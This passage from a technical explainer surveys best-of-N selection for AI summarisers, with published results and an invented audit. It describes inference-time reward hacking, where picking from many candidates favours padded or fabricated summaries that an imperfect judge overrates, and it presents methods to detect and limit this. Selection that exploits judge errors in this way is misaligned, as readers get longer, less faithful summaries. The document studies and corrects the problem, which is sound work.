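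Ichihara and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the rule might work. They prove that a randomised version of it maximises the expected score under the worst possible errors in the judge, as long as those errors are similar for similar outputs. Summaries can easily violate that condition. "The firm cut 400 jobs" and "the firm cut 40 jobs" have nearly the same embedding, but at most one is true. If the judge scores them equally, it makes a serious error on one and none on the other. The agreement score may not separate them either, and it may be higher for the wrong number if most candidates contain it.

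### Penalising unfamiliar text

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unusual a candidate is to the judge itself. Their method, caution, has four steps.

1. Sample ordinary responses from the base model and run them through the reward model, recording its internal representation of each one at a chosen layer.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those representations.
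3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output $P(x, y)$ and the reward model's actual representation $T(x, y)$.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest $r(x, y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2$.

The predictor is accurate on text like its training examples and inaccurate on unfamiliar text, so unfamiliar candidates lose points. Training it requires prompts but no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the candidate. This approach is called pessimistic because it assumes a high score on unfamiliar text is probably too high.

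The researchers tested it on problems with checkable answers, using pools of up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size, then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
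| Familiarity only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model's score with the penalty almost eliminated the decline at large pool sizes. On the other two datasets, the penalty worked better alone. The reward model was evidently making selection worse there, and familiar-looking answers were more often correct.

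That may not carry over to summaries. If a summariser habitually pads its output, padding will be familiar and the penalty will not apply to it. A candidate that reports an unusual but important fact may lose points. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about the judge and the predictor.

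### Agreement with the candidates and the source

ConSUM combines agreement among a model's summaries with a check against the source. *Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency*, by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, illustrates it with a short report that Blue Origin had launched its New Shepard rocket with six tourists on board. One candidate says that Jeff Bezos's firm sent six tourists to space. The source never mentions Bezos, yet this candidate has the highest consistency score, 0.99. Its agreement score is only 0.57, averaged over all four candidates, including its perfect match with itself. ConSUM selects a plainer summary that scores 0.98 for consistency and 0.82 for agreement.

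The method generates 16 candidates and compares each with a set of pseudo-references, other summaries by the same model that stand in for human references. It averages these comparisons to get a consensus score and obtains a consistency score from a judge such as FENICE. After standardising both, it selects the candidate with the highest

$$0.75 \times \text{consensus} + 0.25 \times \text{consistency}$$

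The pseudo-references can be the candidates themselves or a separate sample. Soetedjo and colleagues prefer a separate sample because the candidates should be varied enough to include a good one, while the pseudo-references should reflect what the model usually writes. With 16 candidates and 64 pseudo-references, each document requires 80 generated summaries and 1,024 comparisons.

These are the results on a separate sample from CNN/DailyMail, with FENICE as the consistency judge. ROUGE-1 again measures overlap with the human reference, and the selection did not use FIZZ.

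| Selection rule | BART, ROUGE-1 | BART, FIZZ | Llama-3, ROUGE-1 | Llama-3, FIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 42.28 | 66.36 | 34.83 | 24.98 |
| Consistency only | 42.29 | 64.17 | 35.15 | 31.12 |
| ConSUM | 43.09 | 61.91 | 35.31 | 28.50 |
| Consensus only | 43.36 | 56.62 | 35.15 | 24.73 |

ConSUM chose summaries that resembled the references more than those selected by consistency alone, but they scored lower on FIZZ. For BART, the summaries chosen by all three rules scored lower on FIZZ than the summariser's usual output. ConSUM did improve scores on a third factuality measure, MENLI, but its consensus score is also calculated with MENLI, so part of that gain is expected.

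The 75% weight on consensus may not be the best choice for faithfulness. Soetedjo and colleagues chose it using the average of nine measures on validation data, and seven of those compare the summary with the human reference. CNN/DailyMail's references are flawed, so resembling them is a doubtful goal. A developer who cares most about faithfulness should tune the weight using human checks of summaries against their sources.

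### Merging the candidates

Selection can't produce a summary better than the best candidate. If one candidate covers the cause of an event and another covers its consequences, best-of-N has to discard one of them. In merging, a language model instead writes a new summary from several candidates.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi²*, tested this on summaries that each covered several documents. They generated two to six candidates with different prompts and compared three ways of using them. A model picked the best candidate, merged the candidates without seeing the source documents, or merged them with the documents in view.

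Picking one summary from the candidates barely improved coverage. On 600 sets of news articles, single summaries included 47.1% of the facts in the human references, and the picked summaries included at most 48.3%. When GPT-4o merged five candidates, coverage was 52.7% with access to the source articles and 50.9% without it. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 54.6% with six candidates and the source articles.

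The merged summaries were also longer. Dividing their average length by the number of words per reference fact gives the approximate number of facts in each.

| Method | Words | Words per reference fact | Reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 129 | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o merging, without source | 148 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o merging, with source | 163 | 19.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini merging, without source | 172 | 20.7 | 8.3 |
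| GPT-4o-mini merging, with source | 201 | 22.6 | 8.9 |

GPT-4o-mini's merged summaries are 55% longer than its single summaries and contain about 17% more reference facts, or about one additional fact for every 56 extra words. This suggests that the merged summaries are not efficient, although Cao and colleagues describe them that way. Some of the extra text may convey useful facts that the references omit. Without a comparison with single summaries of the same length, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from merging.

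Cao and colleagues scored preference with GPT-4o, lowering the score when its verdicts changed with the order of the summaries. When GPT-4o merged candidates with the source in view, the score was 0.82 with two candidates, 0.79 with three, 0.85 with five and 0.81 with six, compared with 0.25 for single summaries. They interpret the drop at six as a sign that too many candidates can do harm, but they ran each setting only twice and the score also dipped at three, so the drop could be noise. In a separate check on the news summaries, 56% of GPT-4o's verdicts were inconsistent when the order was swapped, nearly always because it favoured the first summary.

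Three graduate students compared summaries from each method with single summaries on ten sets of documents. They preferred the merged summaries in 29 of 30 comparisons when the model had seen the source and in 23 of 30 when it had not. They preferred the picked summaries in 18 of 30. This supports merging, but the sample is tiny and the students may just have preferred longer summaries.

In *Making, not Taking, The Best-of-N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested a version of merging they call FusioN. They gave a strong multilingual model five samples per prompt and had it write one answer from them. On open-ended chat and translation in several languages, the merged answers did better than best-of-N. Some merged translations even beat the sample that scored highest on the evaluation metric, which no selection rule could have done. Some of the gain may come from the merging model's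 own ability, especially when a weaker model wrote the samples. These comparisons used only pools of five and did not include summarisation, so they don't show whether merging more than five summaries would help.

Unlike selection, merging can also join a name from one candidate to an action from another, making a false claim that neither contained. A merging model that doesn't see the source also can't check the candidates for existing errors. Neither of the automatic measures that Cao and colleagues used counts unsupported claims separately. A cautious developer can check the merged summary's claims against the source and use the best original candidate if the source doesn't support all of them.

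## Choosing the number of candidates and checking the winners

Even with these corrections, a developer needs a second, better measure of quality to choose N, the number of candidates to draw, because the judge's top score keeps rising as the pool grows, whether or not the summaries improve. The developer first applies this measure to a sample of documents to choose N, then uses it to check the winning summaries.

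### Setting N from a calibration sample

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best N from a single round of calibration. It needs two scores for every output in the calibration sample, one from the judge that will do the selecting and one from a better judge that is too slow or expensive to use every day.

1. Draw a large pool of summaries for each of about 100 documents, with the same summariser and temperature as in normal use.
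2. Score every summary with the cheap judge, and turn each score into a percentile within its own document's pool.
3. Score the same summaries with the better judge, and average its scores at each percentile. This gives an estimate of the quality curve $q(u)$.
4. For each N, weight the curve by $N u^{N-1}$, the density of the winner's percentile, to estimate the winner's quality.
5. Find the N at which this estimate stops rising, and round it to a whole number.

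The last step looks for the $n$ that solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At $n = 8$, this is the 88th percentile. Drawing slightly more candidates makes the winner more likely to come from above that percentile, and the equation holds when this shift no longer changes average quality. For the curve $q(u) = u - 0.5u^{20}$ used earlier, the solution is 7.8, which rounds to eight candidates.

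A solution can also be the worst N instead of the best, if quality falls before it rises. HedgeTune relies on the theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, which is too broad as stated. It is safer to calculate the estimate for every N and look at the whole curve. With $M$ summaries per document, ranked from the worst score to the best, and $t_k$ for the better judge's score of the summary ranked $k$, the estimate for one document is

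$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{k=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{k-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, t_k$$

The fraction is the probability that summary $k$ would win if someone drew N of the $M$ summaries at random. With 64 summaries and N = 16, the top-ranked summary has a weight of 25%, and the top eight together have 91%. The better judge can therefore skip most of the low-ranked summaries. But at N = 64 the estimate depends on one summary per document, so the pools should be several times larger than the largest N considered.

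Quality often changes little near its peak. In the example, it is only 0.03 lower with four or 16 candidates than with eight, so noise in a real sample could easily make either look best. The winner's curse also applies again here, since the chosen N is likely to be one whose quality the sample overstated. A cautious developer takes the smallest N whose estimated quality is within one standard error of the highest estimate, then estimates its quality again on documents left out of the calibration.

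### What calibration inherits from the better judge

Calibration treats the better judge's scores as correct. A fault that raises all of those scores equally does no harm, because they still peak at the same number of candidates. A fault that both judges share, such as overrating padded summaries, does cause harm, because the better judge will overrate the same summaries that the weaker judge ranks highest.

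In the example, true quality drops near the top of the cheap judge's range because of the term $-0.5u^{20}$. If the better judge's scores reflect only half of that drop, calibration gives 14 candidates instead of eight, and true quality falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. If they reflect a fifth, calibration gives 45 candidates and true quality falls to 0.63. If they reflect a tenth or less, estimated quality never falls as candidates are added, so calibration gives as many candidates as the developer's budget allows.

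So people also need to check the better judge, especially on the summaries that the weaker judge ranks highest. Readers will learn more about the right N by checking 100 summaries from the top 2% of the weaker judge's scores than by checking 100 random ones. When a developer has no better judge, Khalaf and colleagues suggest an ordinary search, which here means trying several values of N and having people compare the winners.

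### Soft best-of-N

Another way to limit the damage from a faulty judge is to use the softer, random selection that Halder and Pehlevan analysed, known as soft best-of-N. Candidate $i$ wins with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\lambda$, the inverse temperature, sets how much the scores count. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule turns into ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the formula by looking for the rule that maximises the expected score plus a bonus for randomness, with a smaller bonus when $\lambda$ is large.

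The table applies the rule to the five candidates from the length-penalty example. In that example, the padded summary E scored highest, and C gave the same content in fewer words.

| λ | E (5.7) | D (4.9) | C (4.8) | B (2.8) | A (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 52% | 23% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

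E stays the most likely winner at every setting above zero. Soft selection reduces the effect of the judge's mistake about padding without correcting it, and it also reduces the effect of the judge's good decisions. This is why any randomness makes the selection worse on average when the judge is perfect, and why Aminian and colleagues find that smoothing helps most when the judge is poor.

Unlike best-of-N, the soft rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. HedgeTune avoids this by using percentiles instead of raw scores. It sets $\lambda$ so that quality and percentile have zero covariance among the summaries the rule returns. At that point, trusting the judge slightly more would not improve quality further.

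The main advantage of soft selection is that a large pool can't push it to extremes. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base summariser is at most

$$\log\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

which approaches $\lambda$ as N grows, whereas the divergence for ordinary best-of-N keeps growing with $\log N$. In the running example with an unlimited pool, the best $\lambda$ is about 9 and the expected quality is 0.74, almost the same as the peak for ordinary best-of-N.

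A developer who is free to choose N therefore gains little from soft selection, since strict selection from eight candidates gives the same quality with far less computation. Soft selection is more useful when something else fixes the size of the pool, or when the calibration is too uncertain to trust. It can also pick a different summary for the same document each time, even from the same pool.

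Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the pool size instead. It draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and keeps the one with the highest score. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. In the example, a pool averaging about nine candidates would give almost exactly the same result as the soft rule with an unlimited pool.

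### Drawing more only when it is worth it

With a fixed N, the system generates as many summaries for a document whose first summary was excellent as for one whose first ten were poor. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, from November 2026, splits the draw into two batches and uses the first to decide whether to draw the second. It also penalizes the time the user spends waiting.

If the best summary so far is at percentile $u$, the expected gain in percentile from N more candidates is

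$$\mathrm{EI}(u, N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

Eight more candidates add 0.104 on average if the best so far is at the 80th percentile, but only 0.009 if it is at the 95th. The developer sets a penalty for each summary and each second of waiting, say 0.001 and 0.005. If eight more summaries would take four seconds, judging by the first batch, the total penalty is 0.028, so the method draws a second batch only in the first case. If the server is busy and the batch would take 20 seconds, the penalty is 0.108 and the method stops in both cases. The method also chooses the size of the second batch to give the largest gain after subtracting the penalty.

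The true percentile of the best summary is unknown when the first batch is small. A simple estimate tends to be too high, which would make the method stop too early. The researchers therefore trained a regression on other prompts, each with many scored responses. The regression predicts a range of likely percentiles, and the method averages the gain over that range.

Simulations on chat prompts compared the method with best-of-40 at the same average score percentile, using 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. When there was no penalty for waiting, the method needed 10.1% fewer generations. Knowing the percentiles exactly would have raised that reduction to 25%, and drawing candidates one at a time could have raised it to nearly 49%. When the penalty for waiting was high and the delay grew in proportion to the batch size, the method reduced the combined penalty for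 generating and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When the penalty was just as high but the delay didn't depend on the batch size, the method gave no reduction, because a large batch was as quick as a small one.

All these savings are measured at equal judge scores, and nobody checked the quality of the responses independently. With a faulty judge, the method could worsen the results on particular documents. If the judge scores padded summaries higher and the first batch happens to be concise, the scores will be low and the method will draw more candidates until a padded one turns up. A developer can guard against this by capping the two batches together at the calibrated N, so that the adaptive rule can only reduce the number of candidates.

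### Whether best-of-N is a sound rule at large N

The methods above assume that best-of-N is a reasonable rule once N is well chosen. Two theoretical papers disagree about whether it is, and Adam Block of Columbia University co-wrote both. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) came first, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) replies to it.

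Both papers study how close a selection rule can come to a better language model when it can only sample from the base model and consult an imperfect judge. According to Sriraman and Block, the 2025 paper measures success by expected reward, the average true quality of the selected output, and assumes that the judge's scores have a small mean squared error on the base model's ordinary output. Under these assumptions, best-of-N is suboptimal. With many candidates, it selects outputs that the judge overrates, and a more complicated rule does better by penalising outputs that are improbable under the base model. However, if every output is simply right or wrong, best-of-N is optimal when N is well tuned.

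Sriraman and Block change both measures. They judge success by win rate, which is how often the selected output $y$ is truly better than an output $y'$ from a comparison model, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{win rate} = P\big(r^*(y) > r^*(y')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r^*(y) = r^*(y')\big)$$

where $r^*$ is true quality. They measure the judge's error by how often it puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Their argument is that reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody ever observes a numerical true reward. Squared error also changes when someone multiplies all the judge's scores by two, although best-of-N would make exactly the same choices. With these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal, both in the win rate it reaches and in the number of samples it needs. The 2025 paper's regularised rule can do arbitrarily worse.

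The two results are consistent because one concerns win rate and the other expected quality. In an invented example, rule A picks a summary that is half a point better than an ordinary one 70% of the time and half a point worse 30% of the time. Rule B picks one that is half a point better 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time its pick contains a serious fabrication and is five points worse. Rule B has the higher win rate, 90% against 70%, but it loses 0.05 points on average, while rule A gains 0.2.

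Win rate suits comparisons of style or general usefulness, but it doesn't measure how badly a summary loses, so it is a poor guide when rare errors cause most of the harm, as they can in summarisation. The objection that true reward has no natural scale is also weaker for summaries than for chat, because readers can count unsupported claims and missing key points. A developer who wants to tune for win rate can use the calibration method by replacing each of the better judge's scores with its percentile among the scores for the same document. The winners' average percentile is then their win rate against ordinary summaries.

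The papers differ less in practice than in theory. Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. They propose a variant that limits how much more likely selection can make any output, and its performance provably doesn't decline as N grows. They also report that in the 2025 paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the regularised rule or needed fewer samples. Neither paper supports drawing as many candidates as possible and relying on the judge to pick the best.

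### Comparing summaries at equal length

Once N is set, checks on the winners should first account for length. If the winners beat ordinary summaries but are also longer, readers may have preferred them just for their length.

Stiennon and colleagues handled this with a logistic regression on their human comparisons. The model predicts which summary a labeller will choose from two things, the systems that wrote the summaries and the ratio of their lengths:

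$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a system's strength, $L$ is a summary's length and $\gamma$ measures how strongly labellers favour longer summaries. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled preference. In their TL;DR evaluation, length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B supervised summariser and the same model after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model still did better at every length they examined.

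The same calculation works for best-of-N. If $\gamma$ is 1 and winners beat ordinary summaries 65% of the time but are 20% longer, the controlled win rate is 61%. If they were twice as long, it would be 48%, which is no improvement over ordinary summaries.

News articles from CNN/DailyMail provide a worked case with real data. Labellers rated the first three sentences of an article (a baseline called lead-3) at 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summaries at 5.54. But lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references only 314. Among the lead-3 summaries, each extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.34 points. Shortening them by 161 characters should therefore cost

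$$1.61 \times 0.34 \approx 0.55 \text{ points}$$

which brings lead-3 down to 5.68. Its advantage shrinks from 0.69 points to 0.14, so length appears to account for about four-fifths of it.

The result depends heavily on the slope. If we instead lengthen the references to 475 characters, using their own slope of 0.14 points per 100 characters, their score rises to 5.77, and lead-3 is still 0.46 points ahead. In this calculation, length accounts for only a third of the difference. Both calculations are reasonable, and we can't tell from the data which slope is right, because nobody changed the length of individual summaries. The slopes come from comparing long summaries of some articles with short summaries of others.

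Length control can also remove real quality, because the regression attributes part of a longer summary's win to length even when the extra words convey something important. Something like this probably happened with lead-3. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding the 20 cases (out of 143) in which labellers strongly preferred lead-3, usually over a reference that omitted a key point, would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points. The 0.55 points attributed to length and the 0.5 points attributed to these cases add up to more than the whole gap, so the two explanations must overlap, and some of the apparent effect of length is due to content missing from the references.

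A low controlled win rate doesn't prove that the winners are padded, so it is best reported with the raw win rate and a count of key points. The winners' extra length may be justified if they also cover more key points, but not otherwise. A more direct test is to shorten each winner to the length of an ordinary summary without dropping any facts, then have readers compare the two again.

### Why the evaluator has to be independent

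The scores used to choose the winners aren't a reliable measure of their quality, because picking the highest-scoring summaries favors those the judge overrates (the winner's curse). A second model trained on the same human comparisons will overrate them too.

In the earlier example of a judge with a shared error and noise of its own, the candidate the judge scored highest out of 64 was 1.35 points above average in both true quality and the shared error. An evaluator trained on the same data has the same error, so it will measure a gain of 2.70 points, twice the true gain. Averaging over more documents won't correct this, because the error is always in the same direction. An evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the judge's will measure a gain of 1.35 on average, even if it is noisier on each summary.

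Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, PaLM-2 and T5-XXL, the second of which was trained on the same comparisons as the judges. Under reinforcement learning, they measured more over-optimisation with PaLM-2 than with T5-XXL. Because they collected eight PaLM-2 verdicts for each ordering of a pair, they used it only for the largest judges. For best-of-N, the two evaluators gave broadly similar rankings of these judges and ensembles. This gives some support to the ranking, but it doesn't show that T5-XXL measured the size of the gains correctly.

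Training the judge on one half of the human comparisons and the evaluator on the other half is a partial remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an earlier study which did this may have understated the problem, because both models were pretrained on the same data. Any preference the labellers share would also appear in both halves. A prompted model from another developer is a better evaluator, and readers with the source in front of them are better still.

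The judge used for calibration isn't fully independent either. The developer chose N to maximise its scores, so its estimate at that N is likely to be too favourable. Ideally, one judge selects the summaries, a second helps set N, and a third evaluator measures the result on fresh documents.

### Reading an audit

This audit is invented, but a small team could carry out one like it. The developers take 200 documents and draw 64 summaries of each. The winner for N = 4 comes from the first four summaries, the winner for N = 16 from the first 16, and so on. For every document, someone lists ten key points before seeing any summary. Readers who don't know the value of N compare each winner with another ordinary summary of the same document, mark every claim that the source doesn't support, and count the key points. The judge's scores are given in standard deviations above the average candidate.

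| N | Judge's score | Independent win rate | Words | Unsupported claims per summary | Key points covered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% | 61 | 0.40 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 64% | 66 | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 69% | 72 | 0.41 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 66% | 81 | 0.62 | 6.5 |

With one candidate there is no selection, so the first line is the baseline. Its win rate is 50% because readers are comparing two ordinary summaries.

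With four candidates, the winners cover 0.8 more key points, are five words longer, and contain slightly fewer unsupported claims. With $\gamma = 1$, controlling for length lowers the win rate only from 64% to 62%.

At N = 16, summaries cover another half a key point and are six words longer. That is about 12 words per added key point, which is no worse than the baseline's average. Unsupported claims rise by 0.05 per summary, but with 200 documents the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so the rise could easily be chance. The win rate is five percentage points higher than at N = 4, which could also be chance.

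The readers' results rule out N = 64, although a developer who looked only at the judge's score, which is still rising, would choose it. The summaries gain nine words but only a tenth of a key point. Unsupported claims rise by half, an increase of 0.21 that is about three times its standard error. The win rate falls to 66%, or 59% after controlling for length. The judge is now selecting summaries for something other than their content.

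The remaining choices are N = 4 and N = 16. To decide between them, the developers can have readers compare the two sets of winners. For about a quarter of the documents, the best of the 16 summaries is one of the first four, so both rules return the same summary and readers need to compare only the other 150. Suppose readers prefer the best-of-16 summary for 90 of these. That is 60%, more than two standard errors above an even split, so readers prefer N = 16 overall.

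The choice still depends on how much harm an unsupported claim does. If each one cancels out $k$ key points, a winner is worth $5.9 - 0.36k$ at N = 4 and $6.4 - 0.41k$ at N = 16, and the two are equal at $k = 10$. For a news digest, where $k$ might be 5, the developers should choose 16 candidates. For summaries of patients' records, where one false statement about a drug could outweigh everything else in the summary, they should choose four, which also takes a quarter of the computation. They should also check the claims in every winner before anyone relies on it.
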